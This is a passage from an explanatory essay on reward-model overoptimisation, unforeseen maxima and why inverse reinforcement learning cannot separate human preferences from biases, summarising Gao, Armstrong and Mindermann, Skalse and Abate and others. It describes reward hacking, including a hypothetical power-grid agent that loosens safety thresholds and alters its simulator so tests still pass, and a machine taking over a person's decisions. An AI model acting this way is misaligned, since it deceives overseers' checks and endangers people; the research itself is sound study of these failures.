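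They optimised in two ways. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, while reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. They measured how far each had moved from the original policy by the KL divergence. This takes responses from the new policy and averages the logarithm of how much likelier they have become. It is zero if nothing has changed, and for best-of-n it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

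best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. Roughly, a sets how fast the gold score climbs and b sets how strongly it bends back down. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at twice that distance, while the proxy score keeps rising throughout. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it predicted the results up to n = 60,000. This is much stronger evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen.

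Gao and colleagues think the fall in the gold score comes mainly from responses unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Ordinary noise can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable, half of every gain in the proxy would be a real gain, and the gold score would never drop.

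Larger reward models and more comparisons both improved gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original policy had much the same effect as stopping early. Retraining the reward model on fresh labels should also help, but with diminishing returns. If a and b stay the same, k rounds add b·d·log k to the final score, so going from two rounds to four helps only as much as going from one to two.

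### The newer measurements

The same pattern appears in methods that have no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits DPO and related methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the pattern as remarkably consistent across alignment methods and model sizes.

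Gao and colleagues had no clean rule for how the peak depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simple model in which the true scores of possible responses are independent draws from a bell curve with spread σ. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the average gain cannot exceed

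σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2qM)})

where q is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K is well above the logarithm, the comparisons contain no more information to exploit, and further optimisation only risks doing harm.

They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain closely followed the square root of log M, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. Both functions grow slowly. Increasing M from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(log M) by only about 40 per cent. The experiments selected among responses that a fixed model had already written, so they do not show whether the rule holds when training changes the policy itself.

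An imperfect proxy doesn't have to produce a rise and then a fall. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a proxy that is wrong by the same amount on every output. It still ranks the outputs correctly, so optimising it does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors occur on the outputs that optimisation favours.

KL divergence isn't a reliable warning either. Gao and colleagues noted that a small but well-aimed change could greatly alter a policy's behaviour. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports what looks like a case of this in a legal-reasoning model. Between steps 15 and 45 of training, the model's proxy reward rose while its accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50 to 33 per cent, and the KL divergence stayed below 0.01. By the end of training, its answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon.

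Even a good overall score can hide a problem. *CriticHack* (2026) studied robots trained on learned visual rewards and found that one kind of failure became more common while task success rose. Gold models are also only stand-ins for people, so *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (2026) uses repeated human ratings to try to predict how much lightly optimising a proxy would improve the ratings people actually give.

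When Yudkowsky first criticised the happy-faces proposal, Hibbard thought a more accurate judge would solve the problem. His reply, which Yudkowsky quotes in *Magical Categories*, was that a superintelligence's recogniser would be more accurate than people are and would certainly not mistake tiny smiley faces for happy humans.

Raychev and colleagues' results complicate that answer. They trained small judges to imitate a larger gold judge, which had learned from votes on Reddit stories. Judges that reasoned in writing before answering agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered at once. But policies trained with the judges that answered at once reached a higher peak score in seven of eight matched settings. In one run with a reasoning judge, the policy climbed to 803 points on an Elo scale (the rating system used in chess), then dropped to 501. An earlier version of that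 judge, with 79.2 per cent accuracy, produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent.

This is good evidence that accuracy on ordinary examples doesn't guarantee good training, but weaker evidence against reasoning judges in particular, because the gold judge also answered without reasoning and came from the same family of models. When Raychev and colleagues used a different judge, it preferred the answer-only stories in just 42 of 80 cases. Larger judges generally trained better policies, which also gives some support to Hibbard's view. Even so, high-scoring stories could be strange. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories the answer-only policy wrote at its peak began with the same line.

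### Unforeseen maxima and the 2026 catastrophe theorem

MIRI called the general danger the problem of unforeseen maximums. Arbital's online encyclopaedia entry *Unforeseen maximum* describes a programmer who looks at the options she can think of, sees that the highest-scoring one is also good, and expects the machine to choose it. But the machine searches a larger set of options and finds one that scores higher and is bad.

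The entry's example is computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber's proposal to reward a machine for finding better ways to compress its sensory data. He expected this to lead to art and science. Yudkowsky objected that the machine could score much higher by building a device that encrypts simple patterns and then reveals the key. According to the entry, a learned objective can also have unforeseen maxima, especially once the machine becomes more capable.

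*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proved that optimizing a proxy reward function leads to disaster under certain conditions. In the paper's model, a designer passes on information about her true reward function once, perhaps as a set of comparisons. The machine builds a proxy from this information, learns how its environment works, and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

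They define catastrophe by comparing two baselines. A machine that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes is useless but fairly harmless, like an untrained robot that falls over and stays there. A very capable machine that maximises an arbitrary reward function may rearrange the world in ways that nobody wants. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V between the two. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this much information about the true reward:

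bits ≥ (1/p) × D(V, v)

Here v is a number slightly above the average value of maximising an arbitrary reward function. D(V, v) is the KL divergence between a coin that lands heads with probability V and one that does so with probability v. The number p is the chance that a capable machine could bring about the easiest outcome to reach if it tried. p matters because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be possible, so she has to identify enough safe ones that the machine can usually reach at least one of them.

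Suppose V is 0.5, v is 0.01 and p is one in a million. D is then about 2.3 bits, and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits. A comparison between two preselected outputs supplies at most one bit, so the designer would need at least 2.3 million comparisons, 23 times as many as Gao and colleagues' gold model labelled. If p were one in a billion, she would need at least 2.3 billion.

Marklund and colleagues suggest much larger numbers for a coding agent, namely terabytes for each of millions or billions of outcomes. Describing one outcome in full might take a terabyte, but the theorem concerns only the bits needed to pick out a safe outcome. That number is small unless safe outcomes are extremely rare.

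The most doubtful assumption is that the reward of each outcome is independent of all the others. If that were true, a machine that learned one blackout is bad would learn nothing about the next. A second theorem relaxes this by grouping outcomes into clusters that share a reward, with p now the chance of reaching a cluster. Marklund and colleagues argue that p could still be tiny, because similar outcomes should be about equally hard to reach. This is plausible for narrow clusters, but a capable machine can nearly always reach some part of a cluster as broad as "the power grid keeps running safely", and the bound then shrinks to a few bits. The theorem therefore supports MIRI's worry only if reward models generalise badly, and it doesn't show that they do.

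Learning an objective from data doesn't by itself rule out unforeseen maxima. Marklund and colleagues give the example of an agent that manages a power grid and earns reward for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Forbidding this one trick would leave others open, as Soares argued about prohibitions in general.

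A third, more encouraging theorem shows that however little information the designer provides, optimising some proxy by a limited amount will do better than the harmless baseline, as long as some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. This fits the early rise in Gao and colleagues' curves, but the theorem doesn't specify when to stop optimising.

This applies to a machine that keeps maximising an objective fixed at the start. Marklund and colleagues leave open what happens when systems stop training early and then run with frozen parameters, as many do in practice. They also leave open whether a machine could avoid catastrophe by updating its objective as people respond to its actions, which is roughly how the 2017 robots learned to do backflips.

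## Why irrational behaviour does not reveal values

The usual human models either ignore people's mistakes or treat them as random noise. But people put things off, give in to temptation and misjudge risks, and they tend to do so in the same way each time. A machine that knew about these habits could correct for them. However, *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that a machine cannot separate the habits from what the person wants by observing behaviour alone, however much of it the machine sees.

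### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann call whatever turns a person's reward function into behaviour her planner. A planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π:

p(R) = π

The planner p contains all her good sense and biases. The machine observes only her policy π, and has to split it into p and the reward R. To make this task easier, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already knows π perfectly, including what she would do in situations that never arise.

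Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p with p(R) = π. The one-line proof takes p to be the planner that returns π for every reward function.

Every reward function is therefore consistent with everything a person does. When people are rational, watching them in new environments removes much of the ambiguity about their rewards. It doesn't help here, because the machine can already predict what she would do. In Bayesian terms, the probability of her behaviour given R is

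P(π | R) = [sum over all planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)]

and this has no value until somebody supplies P(p), the prior probability of each way of planning. Nor does a good fit confirm a guess about the planner. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that any policy that gives every action some chance is exactly what a noisily rational person would do under some reward function, which need not be her own.

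Suppose Ada always orders cake at lunch and, when a friend asks, says she wanted salad. Answering questions is also behaviour, so her answer is part of her policy too. The following five explanations all fit her behaviour perfectly.

| Explanation | Reward function | Planner | What a machine serving that reward would bring her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Salad is worth more than cake | Gives in to temptation at the counter, answers questions honestly | Salad |
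| Indifferent planner, zero reward | Everything is worth 0 | Orders cake and says "salad" whatever the rewards are | Anything |
| Greedy planner | 1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Cake |
| Anti-greedy planner, reversed reward | −1 for whatever she actually does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Salad |
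| Sensible with both signs reversed | Cake is worth more than salad | Applies the sensible planner to the opposite of her reward function | Cake |

With the greedy planner, Ada is perfectly rational and loves both ordering cake and saying that she wanted salad. With the anti-greedy planner, she hates doing both and always does what she hates most. A machine that acted on the anti-greedy explanation would bring her the salad, but also coffee whenever she would have chosen tea. Armstrong and Mindermann call the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy explanations degenerate.

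### How much a machine can lose

A machine that has to act despite this ambiguity risks a large loss. Let σ be the machine's own policy and Reg(σ, R) its regret if R is Ada's true reward function. Then, whatever σ is,

max over R of Reg(σ, R) ≥ ½ × [max over R and σ′ of Reg(σ′, R)]

There is always some reward function that fits all the evidence and under which the machine's performance is at least half as bad as the worst possible.

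The bound comes from *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017), which studies robots whose reward signal may be wrong. One robot receives a high reward for standing in the shower. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reward is the one for the shower or the one for something useful, like baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann treat a person's behaviour as a similarly unreliable signal.

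The proof pairs each reward function R, with rewards between 0 and 1, with its reverse, 1 − R, which fits the evidence equally well. If the machine collects G over t steps under R, it collects t − G under 1 − R. If M and m are the most and the least that any policy could collect under R, the machine's regret is M − G under R and G − m under 1 − R. These add up to M − m, the worst regret possible under R, so at least one of them is half of that or more. Choosing the R with the largest gap between M and m gives the bound. For example, if the machine brings Ada salad on s days out of ten and cake on the rest, it gets 10 − s days wrong if she wanted salad and s days wrong if she wanted cake, and at least one of those numbers is 5 or more.

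Everitt and colleagues didn't find this surprising, since allowing every possible error leaves no connection between the signal and the truth. Another of their theorems, more worrying for value learning, concerns an agent that treats its reward signal purely as evidence about the true reward, much as MIRI wanted a value learner to do. Even in an easy environment with at most two corrupted states, the agent's worst-case regret could approach 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupted. An agent that simply maximised the signal did equally badly, so treating the signal as evidence is of little use to an agent that doesn't know how the signal is corrupted.

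### Why simpler explanations are no safer

Results like Theorem 1 are common in machine learning and usually harmless, because a preference for simple hypotheses rules out the absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution was to show that the absurd explanations of human behaviour are themselves simple. They measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of something.

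Take any planner and reward function that together produce Ada's behaviour. Applying the planner to the reward function gives π, and this takes hardly any extra code. A few more lines turn π into any of the degenerate explanations. Therefore

K(degenerate explanation) ≤ K(any explanation that fits π) + c

where c is the length of the extra code. This is Proposition 7. Proposition 8 says that reversing the signs of both the planner and the reward function changes the program's length by at most c. If −p is the planner that applies p to the opposite of whatever reward function it receives, then −p(−R) = p(R), which is the same behaviour.

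The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation of Ada is the single symbol 0 and every other explanation is extremely long. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such cases by requiring a "reasonable" language, meaning one in which these conversions are short. They are short in ordinary languages, where the greedy planner, for example, is a loop that remembers the best action found so far. But there is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, so how small c has to be is a matter of judgement.

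Counting running time as well as program length makes no difference. The indifferent planner runs as fast as the policy it copies. The greedy planner would normally be slow because it runs the policy once for each possible action, but a short addition to the program detects this special case and runs the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the planner or the reward function alone doesn't work either, since each degenerate explanation makes one of them trivial.

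These propositions show that the degenerate explanations are close to the simplest, but they do not show whether the sensible one is even simpler. If it were just 10 bits shorter than each of the others, a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit would favour it over each of them by about a thousand to one. The case against Occam's razor therefore also depends on Conjecture 9, which says that the sensible explanation is not close to the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this conjecture but do not prove it.

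They point out that a sensible explanation has to specify the size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The explanation also has to settle what counts as a bias, and people disagree about that. American and Indian subjects explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and after hearing an argument, some people changed their minds about which answer to a decision puzzle was rational. Scholars have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for separating wants from mistakes.

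This is good evidence that the sensible explanation is complex. But a person's behaviour is complex too, so the conjecture depends on whether anything shorter than that explanation can generate it. Similar arguments would seem to count against simplicity in physics, where one could always replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. The conjecture still seems more likely than not to be true, because evolution did not build brains as a reward function plugged into a planner. The shortest program for Ada's behaviour probably describes her in other terms, such as neurons and their connections, and sorting those into wants and mistakes would take extra code.

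### Doing better than the person

Paul Christiano reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015). He imagined having unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The "easy" problem is to use the table to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thought this problem was far from solved, even for a person making simple decisions in a toy world.

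Christiano argued that accuracy, the usual standard for a good model, is the wrong one here. A perfectly accurate model of Ada orders cake whenever she would. To do better than Ada, a machine has to separate the behaviour it should keep from the behaviour it should discard, and it can only do that with a model of her mistakes. "The error model isn't an afterthought — it's the main affair," Christiano wrote. More data doesn't help to train such a model, because data can only be used to check whether it predicts her behaviour correctly.

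Simple error models are good enough in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also acknowledged that cognitive science might show that the question has no well-defined answer. The most principled account of what a human brain is optimised for would probably be reproductive success, which is not what researchers hope to learn.

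### Building in known biases

The most direct response is to include known mistakes in the model of human behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward d days away is valued at 1/(1 + kd) of its full amount. With k = 1, a person prefers $100 today to $110 tomorrow, which is worth only $55 to them now. Thirty days in advance, the same two rewards are worth about $3.23 and $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum but takes the smaller one when the day comes.

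In their main example, a woman sets off for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. If she had wanted doughnuts all along, she could have gone to a nearer branch. The program infers that either she chooses very erratically, or she prefers the café and failed to foresee the temptation. The second is also the sensible explanation of Ada's cake.

They also gave the program three trips by one person, two to the doughnut shop and one to the café. A model without hyperbolic discounting infers that she prefers doughnuts. Their model gave a 59 per cent probability that she prefers the café, and 54 per cent of 50 human judges agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points. The judges were close to evenly split, and because the person was fictional, the test could only compare the program with people's guesses.

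The program avoids Theorem 1 because its list of planners is short. Its noise setting runs from random choice to perfect maximisation, so the list excludes a planner that seeks out the worst option. The program's conclusions depend on that list and can change when planners are added. For example, if the list allows for the walker not knowing that a noodle shop is closed, her route may instead show that she likes noodles. Even a correct model of a person's beliefs can leave their values undetermined, and *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) formally defines the ambiguity that remains.

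When the machine knows the bias, irrational behaviour can be more informative than rational behaviour. *Human irrationality* gives the example of a person near a hole with a prize on either side. A rational person stays away from the hole regardless of which prize she prefers, while an optimist takes the risk and heads for the one she values more. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that an observer can learn exactly how someone trades off two kinds of error in yes-or-no decisions, even if she decides imperfectly. By Theorem 1, this can't hold for every conceivable planner, so the result must depend on some limit on the kinds of mistakes she makes.

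Researchers are still extending the list. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) adds limited attention, drawing on models in which people plan with a simplified picture of the world. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) uses a language model to propose what a person might want and how she would then act, so the human model comes from what the language model has learned about people. As *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out, most of this work treats a person's habits as fixed, although people learn.

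### Learning the planner from data

Nobody has a complete list of human biases, so Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the planner itself. They simulated a rational demonstrator, five biased ones (two kinds of hyperbolic discounter, one short-sighted, one overconfident and one underconfident), and a noisy version of each. The demonstrators moved around random 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares carried rewards or penalties. The researchers represented the planner with a neural network and gave it 8,000 demonstrations.

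They assumed that a demonstrator plans in the same way on similar grids. That assumption alone doesn't distinguish someone who maximises R from someone who minimises −R, so they tried two further assumptions. In one version, the network learned the planner from 7,000 grids with known rewards, then inferred the rewards on the other 1,000. In the other, it was given no rewards but started as a rational planner, which training then adjusted.

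The table gives averages over all twelve demonstrators. The predictions are for new grids with the same rewards but different walls.

| Human model | Share of possible reward recovered | Moves predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed to be perfectly rational | 67.0% | 58.8% |
| Assumed to be Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% | 59.4% |
| Learned from grids with known rewards | 89.5% | 60.0% |
| Learned from a rational starting point | 86.4% | 61.2% |
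| Learned with neither form of help | 2.6% | 69.1% |

The experiment in the last row illustrates Christiano's point. The network that had no help predicted the demonstrators' behaviour best, but the rewards it inferred were almost worthless.

Learning the planner worked better than assuming the wrong one, but it also introduced errors, because neural networks plan inexactly. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planning algorithm, they recovered 98.1 per cent of the reward from the rational demonstrator, compared with 86.9 per cent for the planner learned from known rewards. The exact algorithm made no allowance for bias, yet it also did better than both learned planners on every biased demonstrator without noise. With the noisy but unbiased demonstrator, it recovered only 8.7 per cent. They concluded that machines would need something between pure learning and a fixed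 list of biases.

Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, got much better results by leaving out the planner. They trained a network to predict rewards directly from behaviour, using tasks with known rewards. On Shah and colleagues' grids, it scored almost perfectly with every type of demonstrator. They also tested it on a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and move it to a goal. In the demonstrations, the arm only reached towards the goal, without picking anything up. A robot trained on the inferred rewards closed 82 per cent of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90 per cent for one trained on the true rewards. Methods that imitated the demonstrations made no progress.

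Schwarzer and colleagues proved that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, this method does as well as the behaviour allows. The main condition is that the behaviour and rewards in training come from the same distribution as those the machine meets later. That is easy to arrange in a simulator but hard with people. We could train it on tasks where we have a good idea what someone wants, such as playing chess or parking a car. But we would most need the method where we don't know, and Shah and colleagues warn that people probably have different biases in different tasks. To train it on lunches like Ada's, somebody would have to label each one with what the diner really wanted, which they couldn't work out from her behaviour.

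### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about a person's reward function or planner that no observation of her behaviour could establish. People routinely judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and their judgements often agree. Since Theorem 1 applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share such assumptions.

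It matters a great deal how many labelled examples a machine would need to tell preferences from biases. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic case in which a few are enough. Once told that anchoring on an irrelevant number is a bias, for instance, the machine can understand the psychology literature and fiction, and learn the rest from them. In the pessimistic case, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few labels to separate. Armstrong notes that anchoring is formally very similar to a taste, and that moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust. Without the right categories, a machine could read every psychology paper and learn only what psychologists write, not how to tell biases from preferences.

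A 2026 experiment gives the optimistic case some support. Horter and colleagues had a language model estimate the probability D that a human choice between two answers reflected a cognitive bias. They then set the Boltzmann parameter separately for each comparison:

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D)))

Here θ is the threshold at which a choice starts to lose influence, and k sets how sharply that influence falls. In the training data, three out of four choices favoured the biased answer. The resulting model answered 67.6 per cent of the test questions correctly, compared with 42.4 per cent before training and about 1.7 per cent after training with a fixed β.

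The method needed only 20 normative labels for each type of bias. The researchers used them to check the judge, and reversed its scores if it was systematically getting the direction wrong. Deciding whether to reverse the scores resembles choosing between an explanation and its mirror image in Proposition 8, and the 20 labels were enough to settle it. The judge still had to recognise the bias. Where its accuracy was above 85 per cent, the final model improved on fixed-β training by more than 80 percentage points, and where it was below 55 per cent, the gain was at most one point.

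But Horter and colleagues generated the biased choices artificially, and experts could agree on the answers to their questions. There is no comparable standard for judging whether Ada should have had the cake. The researchers acknowledge that letting a language model overrule people's choices risks being paternalistic.

Knowing a person's weaknesses also makes that person easier to exploit. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) simulated a system that recommends one video a day. When it had data on both users' tastes and their weaknesses, such as cliffhangers, and was designed to maximise viewing, users finished about 77 per cent of the videos but would have been better off doing something else. When it recommended what they would enjoy most, they finished about 46 per cent and benefited. The exact figures depend on an invented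 formula. The harm came from the system's goal, but among the systems that maximised viewing, the one that initially had data only on users' tastes did the least damage.

Even a machine with the right goal might not leave people in charge. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a person is less than fully rational, a machine that can take over her decisions will increase her reward by doing so. Their model does not represent the value of deciding for oneself. MIRI has the same worry about a machine that changes its operator, but here the machine may have understood her values perfectly.

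### Evidence that is not behaviour

Theorem 1 is about a policy, which specifies what someone does in each situation but not how she decides. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob is betting confidently. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. She calls, which fits both motives because she could think she will probably win, based on her cards, or probably lose, based on Bob's manner.

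Her reasoning would show which it was. If she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are above one half, she wants the money. If she estimates them from Bob's behaviour and calls when they are below one half, she wants Bob to win. Two people with the same policy can therefore want different things, and an observer could tell the difference by examining how they reason.

Speech is behaviour, so what people say about themselves isn't automatically exempt from the theorem. It may still help us infer their values if we add an assumption. In a comment on Armstrong's post, Sammy Martin suggests comparing what people do with what they approve of. If we assume that the same preferences lie behind both, any difference between them must come from bias. Ada's order and her answer to her friend differ in this way, but the comparison doesn't show which of them is biased, since she might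 have said "salad" only to sound healthy.

Reading a person's motives from their brain also requires assumptions. Alice's motives are easy to read in Armstrong and Mindermann's example because they wrote her reasoning as a short program, with variables named for her cards and for Bob's behaviour. A brain has no such labels, so a machine would first have to find out which parts of the brain represent the cards and which represent Bob's behaviour.

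## What happens when the model of the human is wrong

Ada often walks to a café with irregular hours, and she always expects it to be open. She values a drink there at 2, the walk at −1 and staying at home at 0. The robot considers these values and one alternative, that she doesn't care about drinks and values the walk at 1. When the café is open, both explanations predict (with β = 1) that she will set out 73 per cent of the time, so her walks don't help the robot choose between them.

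Then she walks to the café on five days when it is closed, and the robot wrongly assumes that she knew it was closed. Someone who wanted a drink and knew the café was closed would have set out only 27 per cent of the time. If the robot started with a 50 per cent probability that she likes the walk, that probability rises to 73 per cent after one such day and above 99 per cent after five. A robot that understood her mistake would have stayed at 50 per cent.

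A robot with the correct model of Ada cannot determine her rewards from the data, so it remains unsure. With the wrong model, it becomes confident in a mistaken answer, and more data of the same kind makes it more confident. This is called misspecification, which means the learner's model omits the truth or describes it wrongly.

### Ways to misread a person

The closed café example comes from Steinhardt and Evans (2017), who use it in *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* to show what happens when a learner misjudges what someone knows. They also imagine a program that monitors a person's keystrokes. She keeps forgetting her passwords, and the program infers that she likes resetting them.

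A learner can also be wrong about what a person is able to do. If it thinks she could have done something that was impossible for her, it may infer that she wanted to avoid it. Even recognising an action can involve assumptions about values. Suppose a film shows a pilot hitting an attacker by reflex. A program that labels the blow as an ordinary action treats it as evidence of what the pilot wants, but philosophers might dispute that a reflex is such evidence.

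Long-term plans cause a different problem. Suppose someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks predicts her behaviour correctly 99 per cent of the time. A model that includes her real goal could be right 100 per cent of the time, but a small error elsewhere in the model could reduce its accuracy to below 99 per cent, and a learner that selects for accuracy would then infer the wrong goal. This is more likely with data from internet companies, which record a student reading course notes but often not the exam she was studying for.

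Steinhardt and Evans think it reasonable to expect that a model with the right goal would also predict finer details, such as which notes a person reads. But they point out that in language modelling, programs that ignored grammatical structure predicted the next word better than programs built around it.

In another simulation, a person had nine days to write a paper and finished it on the last day. A learner that assumed she was rational apart from random noise was very confident after six days that she didn't care about the paper. When she finished it, the learner attributed all her behavior to noise and returned roughly to its starting estimate. A learner that allowed for hyperbolic discounting never became confident that she didn't care.

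### Which errors a learner can tolerate

Better human models reduce these errors, but Skalse and Abate argue that removing them all is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains. We therefore need to know how wrong a model can be before the inferred reward function becomes useless. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows which errors each of the usual models tolerates when data are unlimited.

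Let f be the human model that the learner assumes, and g the rule that the person really follows. Each turns a reward function into a policy. If her true reward function is R, the learner observes g(R) and looks for a reward function R′ that would produce the same policy under its own model:

f(R′) = g(R)

A learner may assume that people behave as model f predicts when they actually behave according to g. If a person's true reward function is R, the learner infers a reward function R′ for which f predicts the behaviour it observes. The model f is robust to misspecification with g if every such R′ is equivalent to R. The definition also requires that the learner infer an equivalent reward function when f is correct, and that it never see behaviour f rules out. "Equivalent" can mean that R and R′ have the same best policies or, more strictly, that they rank all policies in the same order.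 The ranking matters when a machine can't find or carry out the best policy.

| Assumed human model | Errors that still give the right best policies | Errors that still give the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | None | None |
| Boltzmann-rational | Any, if she sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Any, if she acts as the model predicts for some reward function with the same best policies | A wrong weight on unpredictability |

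The maximum causal entropy model describes someone who maximises her reward plus a bonus for making unpredictable choices. The weight in the table sets the size of that bonus.

The Boltzmann model tolerates some departures from its assumptions, but a robot using it can still misjudge what a person wants. A summary of *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a person who usually takes the best action and occasionally picks one at random. Suppose Ada orders tea 90 per cent of the time, and coffee and water 5 per cent each. The robot correctly infers that tea is her favourite. But it also infers that she likes coffee and water equally, even if she much prefers coffee, so it may bring her water when the tea runs out. If Ada wants salad but gives in to temptation and orders cake on most days, the robot gets even her favourite wrong, because she doesn't take the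 best action most often.

The conditions are strict because a model tolerates an error only if it looks like a harmless change in the reward function. Skalse and Abate prove that an assumed model f is robust to a person's actual behaviour g only if she behaves exactly as f would predict for some reward function equivalent to hers. Under perfect optimality, reward functions with the same best policies all predict the same behaviour, so the model tolerates no deviation. The Boltzmann model tolerates slightly more. Potential shaping, moving reward between the possible results of one action, and multiplying every reward by a positive number all preserve the ranking of policies. Only multiplication changes the predicted behaviour, and it does so exactly as changing β would, so the learner can be wrong about β but nothing else.

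### A slightly wrong discount factor

None of these models is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose Ada and Bea both discount at 0.8, but the robot assumes 0.9. Bea's rewards are the same as Ada's, except that she gets an extra 40 for entering the park and loses 50 for leaving it and 10 for each further day she stays. At a discount factor of 0.8, a penalty of 50 tomorrow cancels a bonus of 40 today, so Bea behaves just like Ada, and the robot must infer the same reward function for both. But at 0.9, a one-day visit to the park is worth 5 less under Bea's rewards than under Ada's. The two reward functions can therefore rank the robot's plans differently, in which case the robot must be wrong about at least one of the women.

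A better estimate of the discount factor doesn't solve this, because even if the robot assumed 0.81, multiplying Bea's extra rewards by 100 would make the gap 50.

Mistakes about the environment have the same effect. In the example of Ada's bus ride, moving reward between the café and the park can leave the trip's average value unchanged under the true odds of reaching each, but change it under the odds the robot assumes.

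*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, contrary to what Skalse and Abate expected in 2023. The paper uses a distance between reward functions that is 0 when their rankings match, 1 when they are opposite and about 0.5 when they are unrelated. If the discount factor or the environment's dynamics are even slightly wrong, none of the standard models can guarantee a distance below 0.5.

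They also considered small errors in the predicted behaviour. If behaviour changes smoothly with reward, as it does in the Boltzmann model, an arbitrarily small error can reverse the ranking. Someone who likes tea very slightly behaves almost exactly like someone who dislikes it very slightly. Requiring rewards to be large doesn't help, because shaping terms can account for nearly all their size.

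These worst-case theorems show that some reward functions would lead the learner badly astray, not that a typical person's would. To mislead it that badly, Bea's feelings about the park would have to be very strong and cancel out almost perfectly. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible reward functions can remove the problem. For example, a wrong discount factor does no harm if only one move in the whole environment carries any reward. But the person's actual reward function has to satisfy the restriction, and the learner can't establish that by watching her.

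### Experiments with imperfect models

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) were more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They represented a reward function as a list of numbers, θ, and measured the human model's error as the KL divergence between the person's real choices and the model's predictions.

Hong and colleagues also examined the worst case. They found that when actions are continuous, as in steering, any set of demonstrations could have come from a person who is extremely close to the assumed model but whose rewards the learner infers with a squared error more than half of the largest possible. They constructed this person by altering her choices only at the exact actions in the data. They think real biases are unlikely to look like this, which seems right.

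Their main theorem excludes such cases:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence

The average is over the states the person actually visits, and c measures how sharply the fit worsens as θ moves away from its best value. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the expected squared error is at most 0.04, and halving the divergence halves the bound. The theorem assumes strong log-concavity, which roughly means that if raising a reward makes an option less attractive, raising it further can't make the option attractive again.

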